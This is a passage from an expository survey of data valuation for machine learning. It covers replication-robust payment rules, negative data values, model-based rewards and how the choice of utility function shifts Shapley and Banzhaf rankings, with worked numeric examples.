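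Agarwal and colleagues use this example and prove a general result. If a market does not know who is behind each dataset, no rule can both pay out the whole total and make copying unprofitable. They choose to give up the total. Their rule, Shapley-Robust, starts with each dataset's Shapley share and multiplies it by

$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\text{similarity}(i,j)\Bigr)$$

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for exact copies. With λ = log 2, each exact copy on the market halves the payment for a dataset. The copier in the example then receives 17 cents for two listings, compared with 25 cents for one.

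The penalty also affects sellers who have done nothing wrong. Before anyone copies, the two sellers already receive only 25 cents each, and half of the dollar goes unpaid. A different formula would not avoid this. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty f that depends on total similarity x prevents copying only if

$$(c+1)\,f(x+c)\le f(x)$$

for any number of copies c. A single copy must therefore at least halve the payment, whether it comes from the same seller or from a stranger who collected the same data independently.

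Agarwal and colleagues state that their rule still satisfies the other three axioms, but the penalty can break symmetry. Suppose two sellers supply the same temperatures, one in Celsius and the other in Kelvin. A regression model can use either series equally well, so symmetry requires equal payments. But the cosine similarity to a third dataset, one of the measures Agarwal and colleagues suggest, can differ between the two series, which would make the penalties unequal.

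The Banzhaf value discourages copying without measuring similarity. In the example with two sellers, it leaves the copier's income at 50 cents. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A copy adds value only to coalitions that contain no other version of the same data. If an owner makes k copies, each of the k + 1 versions has a 1/2ᵏ chance of joining a random coalition that contains none of the others, so the owner's total is the original Banzhaf value multiplied by (k + 1)/2ᵏ. One copy leaves the total unchanged, and further copies lower it.

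Han and colleagues assume that returns diminish and that copies add nothing to the original. They prove that, under the Shapley value, the copier's total then rises with each copy and approaches what the data would earn on its own, because one of many copies will nearly always arrive before the other owners' data. The next table shows what happens when the owner of point 1 makes copies in the three-point game, with the total payout fixed at 42 dollars.

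| Copies of point 1 | Shapley | Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17.5 | 16.9 |
| One | 21.7 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Two | 23.9 | 13.1 | 19.3 |
| Three | 25.2 | 8.8 | 16.3 |

With enough copies, the copier's Shapley total approaches 30 dollars, the utility of point 1 alone. Normalising the Banzhaf value restores much of the incentive to make one copy. After that copy, the plain Banzhaf values of points 2 and 3 fall from 16.5 and 9.5 to 12.25 and 6.75, so all the values add up to only 36.5. Scaling them up to 42 gives part of the difference to the copier. In the example with two sellers, normalising restores the whole gain, and the copier again gets two thirds of the dollar. The problem is smaller when datasets overlap less, because copying takes less away from the others.

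Under the unnormalised Banzhaf value, copying still cuts the honest seller's income from 50 cents to 25, and the market pays out only three quarters of the dollar. If the operator keeps the rest, it profits from copying and has little reason to prevent it.

Han and colleagues also give an exact test for other semivalues. For every coalition size, the test adds up the weight that the rule puts on the copier's contributions to coalitions of that size or smaller. If copying never increases this sum, the copier never gains by copying. Putting more weight on medium and large coalitions usually helps a rule pass the test, but Beta Shapley usually puts less weight on them. A seller might add a little noise to the copies to avoid detection, but if the disguised copies add at most ε in value to one another, the extra gain from disguising them is at most (k + 1)ε.

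They use the test to design a Robust Shapley value, which lowers the weights on small coalitions and leaves the others unchanged. In the three-point game, it pays 12, 12.67 and 7.33 dollars, and the owner of point 1 would receive slightly less after making a copy. But the payments add up to only 32 dollars even if nobody copies. Because the size weights no longer add up to 1, the rule also breaks the dummy player axiom and satisfies only its null-player form.

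Han and colleagues tested these rules with neural networks on land-cover data and two photo collections. Under the Shapley value, the copier's share of the payout grew with the number of copies in every setting. They report that the Banzhaf value and the Robust Shapley value resisted copying, while leave-one-out values were sensitive to randomness in training.

The impossibility result depends on sellers being anonymous. If the market verifies who owns what and treats each owner as one player, extra copies in the same account change nothing, and an efficient rule still pays the two sellers 50 cents each. The market then has to catch people who trade under several names or sell data taken from others. Asymmetric Data Shapley, which restricts the arrival orders, also pays out the full total, but it needs reliable records of which data came first.

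A market can also make false names expensive. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market in which everyone who supplies data must also buy the model. Suppose the model is worth one dollar to each participant. Two sellers with identical data each pay one dollar and receive half of the two dollars collected. If one of them joins under two names, that seller pays two dollars and receives two thirds of the three dollars collected, which is also two dollars. Copying therefore brings no profit, even though the market pays out everything it collects.

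Wang, Deng and colleagues' royalty scheme has no such protection. They assume that owners are honest, and they leave to future work both copying and the merging or splitting of collections to gain a larger share. They expect the scheme to work best with a few large owners, whom a developer could presumably identify more easily than thousands of small ones.

### Negative values

A payment scheme also needs a policy for data that makes the model worse. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres, the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspect its patients were unusual. In the full dataset, older people were more likely to receive the diagnosis, but in Nottingham, patients with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age.

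Efficiency requires all the values, including negative ones, to add up to the total. If three centres have values of $30, $20 and −$8, the buyer pays $42 and the third centre must pay $8 so that the other two receive a total of $50. Few centres would join a scheme that might charge them because their patients are different. Ghorbani and Zou avoid this problem because they do not propose paying people exactly their value.

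Wang, Deng and colleagues set negative values to zero before calculating the shares. The first two centres then divide 42 dollars in the ratio 30 to 20 and receive 25.20 and 16.80, so the third centre's data reduces their payments. If that data lowers the utility by 8 whatever other data is present, leaving it out would be better. The model would then be worth 50 dollars, and the two centres could receive their full 30 and 20.

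Setting negative values to zero also breaks linearity. A dataset worth −8 dollars for one product and 10 dollars for another counts as 10 dollars if the market values the products separately, but only 2 dollars if it values them together. In the royalty experiments, the team also valued five text sources by how much they helped a language model generate mathematics problems. Wikipedia had a positive value, while the others had very low or negative ones. With the negative values set to zero, Wikipedia would receive most of the royalty, even if its contribution was small.

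### Paying with models

Some contributors want a better model more than they want money. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers hospitals that pool their records to predict how a disease will progress. There may be no revenue to divide, and some hospitals with valuable data may be unable to pay to take part. The paper proposes rewarding each hospital with a trained model, with better models going to hospitals that contributed more.

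A model can be copied at almost no cost, so one hospital's reward doesn't reduce what is left for the others. If the full dataset is worth 42, three hospitals can each receive a model worth 42, for a combined value of 126. There is no fixed total to divide. Sim and colleagues therefore replace efficiency with the feasibility and weak efficiency conditions in this list:

- Non-negativity: no reward has a negative value.
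- Feasibility: no reward is worth more than the model trained on all the data.
- Weak efficiency: at least one party receives a model worth as much as that one.
- Individual rationality: every party's reward is worth at least as much as a model trained on its own data.
- Fairness: useless data earns nothing, and interchangeable datasets earn equal rewards. A party that contributes more than another to some coalition, and never less, earns more. A party that improves its data also earns more if a better reward is possible.
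- Stability: no group could leave and give every one of its members a better model. This condition is optional.
- Group welfare: the combined value of the rewards should be as large as possible, though the scheme need not reach the maximum.

Linearity is not on the list, but Sim and colleagues still start from the Shapley value. The party with the highest Shapley value, φ_max, receives the full model, and party i's reward is worth

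$$r_i=U(N)\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho}$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values. Lower settings bring the other parties closer to the full model.

Proportional rewards can leave a party worse off than if it had worked alone. In Sim and colleagues' example, two parties have data worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. The first party receives the full model, worth 8. The second receives a model worth 4.8, less than the 5 it could get by training on its own data. Setting ρ to 0.9 raises the second party's reward to 5.05.

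Suppose the points in the three-point game are the records of three hospitals. Proportional rewards are worth 42, 39.5 and 22.2. Hospitals 2 and 3 would both do better by leaving to train a model together, which would be worth 40. With ρ = 0.8, the rewards are about 42, 40 and 25.3, and hospital 2 no longer gains by leaving. Rewards that can be copied avoid the conflict that arose when these hospitals had to divide 42 units of money, where even the least core left some group 14 units short of what it could earn on its own.

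The scheme has to deliberately make some models worse. Before training the model that a party receives as its reward, the central organiser adds noise to the other parties' data, and adds more if the recipient contributed less. It leaves the recipient's own data unchanged, so that the recipient cannot improve the model by training it again on the same records. Giving everyone the full model would require no extra resources and would maximise group welfare, but then a hospital would have no reason to contribute more than the minimum.

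Sim and colleagues measure utility by how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters, so hospitals with different kinds of patients do not have to agree on one test set. But a reward that is more valuable by this measure does not always predict better. In tests on diabetes and house-price data, about 15% of the rewards gave worse predictions than a model trained on the recipient's own data.

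*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) keeps weak efficiency in a later scheme of this kind, so at least one party again receives the full result. *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards* (2021) objects to rewarding contributors with a trained model, because that ties them to one task and one model design. It proposes giving them synthetic data generated from the pooled records, which they can use to train whatever models they need.

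A model is easy to copy, but its value can depend on who else has it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a hedge fund that would pay extra to be the only buyer of a useful dataset, although they leave such effects out of the market they propose. If the three hospitals were competing investment funds, giving all of them the full model could reduce what each earned from it, and they would again have a limited total to divide.

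## How the choice of utility function changes values and ranks

The efficiency axiom constrains data values only after someone has chosen a utility function, and it does not determine that choice. Researchers must decide how to score every coalition whether or not they keep the axiom. Tamine and colleagues note in their work on preference data that data values are always relative to a utility and a set of weights.

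### Decisions that leave the final model unchanged

A developer has to decide how to train and test a model on the full dataset, but data valuation also needs a score for every smaller coalition, including many that nobody would train on. Diehl and Wilson study three decisions that do not affect the finished model but can change the values: how to treat very small training sets, how to scale the score, and how heavily to penalise false positives.

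Their example for small training sets is a company that plans its stock with a linear regression and uses Data Shapley to divide the profit. The company has 1,000 records with 100 input variables each. The regression has no unique solution for a coalition (a subset of the records) with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could reasonably switch to ridge regression, which favours small coefficients and always has a solution, or give these coalitions the same utility as the empty set. The OpenDataVal software instead ignores coalitions of fewer than five points by default, whatever the dataset.

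In the three-point game, suppose the analyst decides that a model trained on one data point is no better than an untrained one.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, single points scored as before | 17 | 16 | 9 | 42 |
| Shapley, single points scored as 0 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

Point 1 drops from first to last, because its lead came from what it achieves alone. Both sets of values satisfy efficiency.

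For false positives, Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit:

$$\text{NB}=T-\frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

T is the true-positive rate, F is the false-positive rate, and p determines how heavily false positives are penalized. A one-point rise in F cancels a one-point rise in T at p = 0.5 and a 1.5-point rise at p = 0.6. Suppose training email A has a value of 6 for T and 3 for F, while email B has 4 and 1.5. By linearity, their net-benefit values are 3 and 2.5 at p = 0.5, but 1.5 and 1.75 at p = 0.6, where B ranks above A.

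### Squaring the utilities

Rescaling the score, for example from mean squared error to root mean squared error, doesn't change which model scores best. But semivalues average the differences between scores, and a nonlinear rescaling stretches some differences more than others.

Squaring every utility in the three-point game keeps the coalitions in the same order but changes the order of the Shapley values.

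| | Shapley, original | Shapley, squared | Leave-one-out, original | Leave-one-out, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 17 | 658 | 2 | 164 |
| Point 2 | 16 | 696 | 10 | 740 |
| Point 3 | 9 | 410 | 6 | 468 |
| Sum | 42 | 1,764 | 18 | 1,372 |

Points 1 and 2 swap places. The formula that Jia and colleagues use for the difference between two Shapley values shows why. With three points, it reduces to

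$$\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[U(1)-U(2)+U(13)-U(23)\bigr]$$

Point 1's value minus point 2's is ½(10 − 8) = 1 with the original utilities and ½(500 − 576) = −38 with the squares. Squaring widens the gap between 32 and 40 more than the gap between 20 and 30, so point 2's advantage when combined with a third point now outweighs point 1's advantage alone.

The Shapley values for the squared utility also satisfy efficiency, since they add up to 42². Dividing $42 in proportion to them would pay the owners $15.67, $16.57 and $9.76 instead of $17, $16 and $9.

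Diehl and Wilson point out that leave-one-out ranks data points in the same order under any increasing rescaling of the utility. A point ranks higher when less utility remains without it, and an increasing function preserves the order of the remaining utilities, although the points' values do change.

Some pairs of points keep their order under every semivalue. Point 2 has a higher utility than point 3 both alone and alongside point 1, so no increasing rescaling of the utility can put point 3 ahead. In *Desirability and social rankings*, Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024) call a player with this kind of lead strictly more desirable than the other. Point 1 has no such relation to either of the other points.

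Rescaling may also matter less when there are many data owners. Tamine and colleagues' theorem on smooth utilities shows that the leading part of a dataset's Shapley value depends on the gradient of the utility at the population average. By the chain rule, a smooth increasing rescaling multiplies that gradient by the same positive number for every dataset, so the leading parts keep their order. The remainder could still change the ranking, because the leading part exceeds it only by a factor that grows like log I, where I is the number of owners, and log I is only about 7 for a thousand owners. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy, which is not smooth because it jumps whenever a prediction changes.

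### How far payouts and ranks move

Diehl and Wilson measured the effect of each decision on real data, mostly from medical and social applications. They used logistic regression for three classification tasks and ridge regression for two regression tasks, and changed one decision at a time:

- They treated all coalitions below a cutoff size as untrained, with cutoffs of up to 10% of the dataset.
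- For regression, they switched between mean squared error and its square root.
- For classification, they tried 100 settings of p between 0.5 and 0.6.

The Shapley payouts were scaled so that the average contributor received 1, and sensitivity was measured as the difference between each data point's best and worst outcome. In the credit dataset, changing the cutoff could move the median contributor's payout by about 5, and some payouts by as much as 15. Most contributors' payouts were sensitive to the cutoff in the other datasets too.

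These ranges show the extremes for each person separately, so no single change of cutoff would move everyone that far. Sampling error can also widen them, because each runs from the lowest of several estimates to the highest. Even so, a contributor in the credit data whose payout could vary by five times the average would have good reason to ask how the analyst chose the cutoff.

Diehl and Wilson compared Shapley and Banzhaf rankings. Shapley rankings were especially unstable when the cutoff changed, while Banzhaf rankings hardly moved, because the Banzhaf value gives small coalitions almost no weight. But when the researchers rescaled the error or changed the cost of false positives, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings.

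The effect on data cleaning was smaller. Under a filter that drops the lowest-ranked 10% of points, 2% to 5% of all points were dropped under some utilities and kept under others, so at least half of the points removed were the same under every utility tested.

Diehl and Wilson measured payouts only for the Shapley value, because efficiency gives its total a clear meaning. They also mistakenly credit Jia and colleagues (2019) with arguing that efficiency is unnecessary because Shapley values need not represent money. Jia and colleagues list efficiency as a desirable property and criticize one of their own shortcuts because it cannot satisfy both efficiency and additivity. The argument about money appears in Wang and Jia's later paper on the Banzhaf value, which may explain the mistake.

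### Choosing a utility to favour someone

An analyst can choose the utility function to favor a particular contributor. For example, if a friend owns point 3, the analyst can give any single point the score of an untrained model, which raises the friend's share from 9 to 14 dollars out of 42. The resulting values still satisfy all four Shapley axioms.

Diehl and Wilson show that finding a favourable utility takes little extra computation. With a short list of defensible utilities, the analyst can try them all. There are many more combinations of rules for small coalitions, because the analyst could choose a different rule for each size. But a group's total value is a sum of separate terms for each coalition size, so the analyst can pick the best rule for one size at a time. When the analyst is choosing how heavily to penalise false positives, a group's total is linear in the penalty p/(1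 − p), so they only need to check the two ends of the permitted range.

The method works for groups as well as individuals. In tests on random groups containing 10% of the data, some members' losses did not cancel the others' gains. An honest analyst can run the same search to see how much a contributor's payment depends on debatable decisions, and publish the range of possible payments.

### Linearity when only order matters

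The case for dropping efficiency relies partly on the idea that the units of utility have no meaning in machine learning. This idea also creates a problem for linearity, which the researchers who drop efficiency keep. A semivalue treats a rise in utility from 10 to 20 as being as important as a rise from 30 to 40. If only the order of the coalitions matters, nothing justifies treating the two rises equally, and the squared utilities are as good as the originals.

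Some rules use only the order of the coalitions. One that Aleandri and colleagues study, CP-majority, compares two players across every coalition that contains neither of them, and the player who would be the better addition to more of those coalitions wins. In the three-point game, points 1 and 2 tie, because point 1 is the better addition to the empty coalition and point 2 is the better addition to the coalition containing only point 3. Points 1 and 3 also tie, but point 2 beats point 3 by two coalitions to none, so the comparisons don't form a consistent ranking.

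Another rule, lex-cel, counts how often each player appears in the best coalition, then breaks ties with the next best, and so on. All three points are in the best coalition, points 2 and 3 form the second best, and points 1 and 2 the third, so the ranking is 2, 3, 1. *Mill's canons meet social ranking* (2025) describes a third rule, the Ordinal Banzhaf Index, which counts how often adding a player improves a coalition's position minus how often it worsens it. Here adding a point always improves the position, so all three points tie.

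Ignoring the units therefore doesn't settle the ranking, and it discards information needed to combine results from different tests. An engineer who knows only how the coalitions rank on phishing emails and how they rank on other spam cannot work out how they rank on both together. With linearity, the engineer can combine the values from the two tests.

A supporter of semivalues can reply that someone who wants only a ranking of data points can still care how much coalitions differ in utility. Accuracy has a natural unit, one correctly classified test example. For a single example the utility is 0 or 1, so an increasing rescaling multiplies all the values by the same positive number. The separate values for each test example in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* therefore avoid the squaring problem. Linearity then adds only the assumption that every test example counts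 equally, and a hospital that considers a missed tumour five times as bad as a false alarm can change the weights. This defence is good for classification but weaker for regression, where an analyst could just as reasonably square the error on each example or not.

### A geometric measure of stability

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* presents a method for checking how much a ranking depends on the metric. The method applies when developers must choose between accepted metrics, such as accuracy and F1, and when they combine two goals, such as a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness, with an adjustable weight.

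Many metrics for two-class problems depend on two numbers: λ, the share of test examples that the model correctly labels positive, and γ, the share that it labels positive at all. Each training point has a semivalue for λ and another for γ, which give its position on a plane. Accuracy equals 2λ − γ plus a constant. F1 is a ratio, so the researchers replace it with a linear approximation that depends on λ alone. If training point A is at (3, 1) and B is at (4, 5), A ranks higher under accuracy, by 5 to 3, but B ranks higher under the approximation to F1, by 4 to 3.

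Each metric corresponds to a direction on the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. Turning the direction eventually makes pairs of points swap. The robustness measure is

$$R_p=\frac{\text{average angle before } p \text{ pairs swap}}{45^\circ}$$

where the average covers every starting direction. The maximum of 1 occurs when all the points lie on one line through the origin, because then every pair swaps at the same angle.

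The researchers tested eight datasets, each with 100 training and 50 test examples. They used the same learning algorithm and sampled arrival orders for every metric, so only the metric could change the ranking. The table shows the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings for five of the datasets, where −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

| Dataset | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
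|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that nearly three quarters of all pairs changed order. On the credit data, the ten points with the highest Shapley values for accuracy and the ten with the highest for F1 had fewer than two points in common, on average. For the Banzhaf value, the two sets had more than nine points in common.

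The Banzhaf value had the highest correlation on seven of the eight datasets and the highest R₅₀₀ on all eight. Its points lay close to a single line. On the Titanic data, this was because the values for λ and γ agreed most in medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight.

R₅₀₀ can be misleading about a particular choice of utility function, though. On the Pol data, the Banzhaf value scored 0.19 and the Shapley value 0.09, although the Banzhaf ranking changed more between accuracy and F1. R₅₀₀ averages over every direction on the plane, including some that would give a model a higher score for making mistakes, while a developer usually considers only two or three sensible metrics.

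The Banzhaf value also lost its advantage when the researchers compared accuracy with negative log-loss, which takes the model's confidence into account. It was more stable than the Shapley value on only three of the eight datasets, and on the cpu data its correlation was −0.53, compared with 0.55 for the Shapley value. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover log-loss. Together with Diehl and Wilson's mixed results, this suggests that the Banzhaf value protects well against arbitrary rules for tiny coalitions but not against every change of metric.

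The method used to fill in missing data can also change the rankings. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted entries from nine data tables and filled the gaps in 12 different ways. In one example, the Shapley rankings after two methods had a correlation of only 0.32. The researchers call such changes statistically significant, but their test shows only that the two rankings are related, not that they differ by more than sampling error would explain. Leave-one-out rankings, which are stable under rescaling, also changed considerably when the data changed.

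A developer can test the utility function directly when the task has a measurable result. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, kept the nearest-neighbour model but replaced its utility function with one they considered more natural. The new Shapley values were better at finding mislabelled data on most datasets. Payments cannot be tested this way because there is no list of correct payments to compare them with.

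### Tying utility to revenue

When data values are used to set payments, the natural choice is to measure utility in money. If the model earns 42 dollars, the square of that figure is not its revenue. Diehl and Wilson find this approach promising because it matches the original meaning of utility in game theory, which is what a coalition could earn by itself.

A developer observes revenue only for the model it sells. Suppose one customer pays a dollar for each point of accuracy gained, and another pays 42 dollars for any model that gains at least 38 points and nothing for a worse one. The model trained on all three data points gains 42 points of accuracy, so it earns 42 dollars from either customer.

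| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar for each point of accuracy | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| 42 dollars for a gain of at least 38 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

With the second customer, only the full set and the pair {2, 3} earn anything, so point 1 is a null player. No one can tell from the developer's accounts which row is right unless the contract also states what worse models would have earned. Otherwise someone has to estimate those amounts, and for a coalition of ten records out of a thousand the estimate would be little more than a guess.

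It is also uncertain how much each kind of error matters. A hospital may know that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan, but not exactly how that compares with a missed diagnosis, and Diehl and Wilson's tests show that even a modest range of weights for these errors can change the ranking. Naggita and LaChance doubt that data values are suitable for setting prices, and want anyone who uses them to publish the intended use and design choices. Contributors would be better protected if they agreed on those choices before anyone calculated the values, when they don't yet know which utility function would pay them most.
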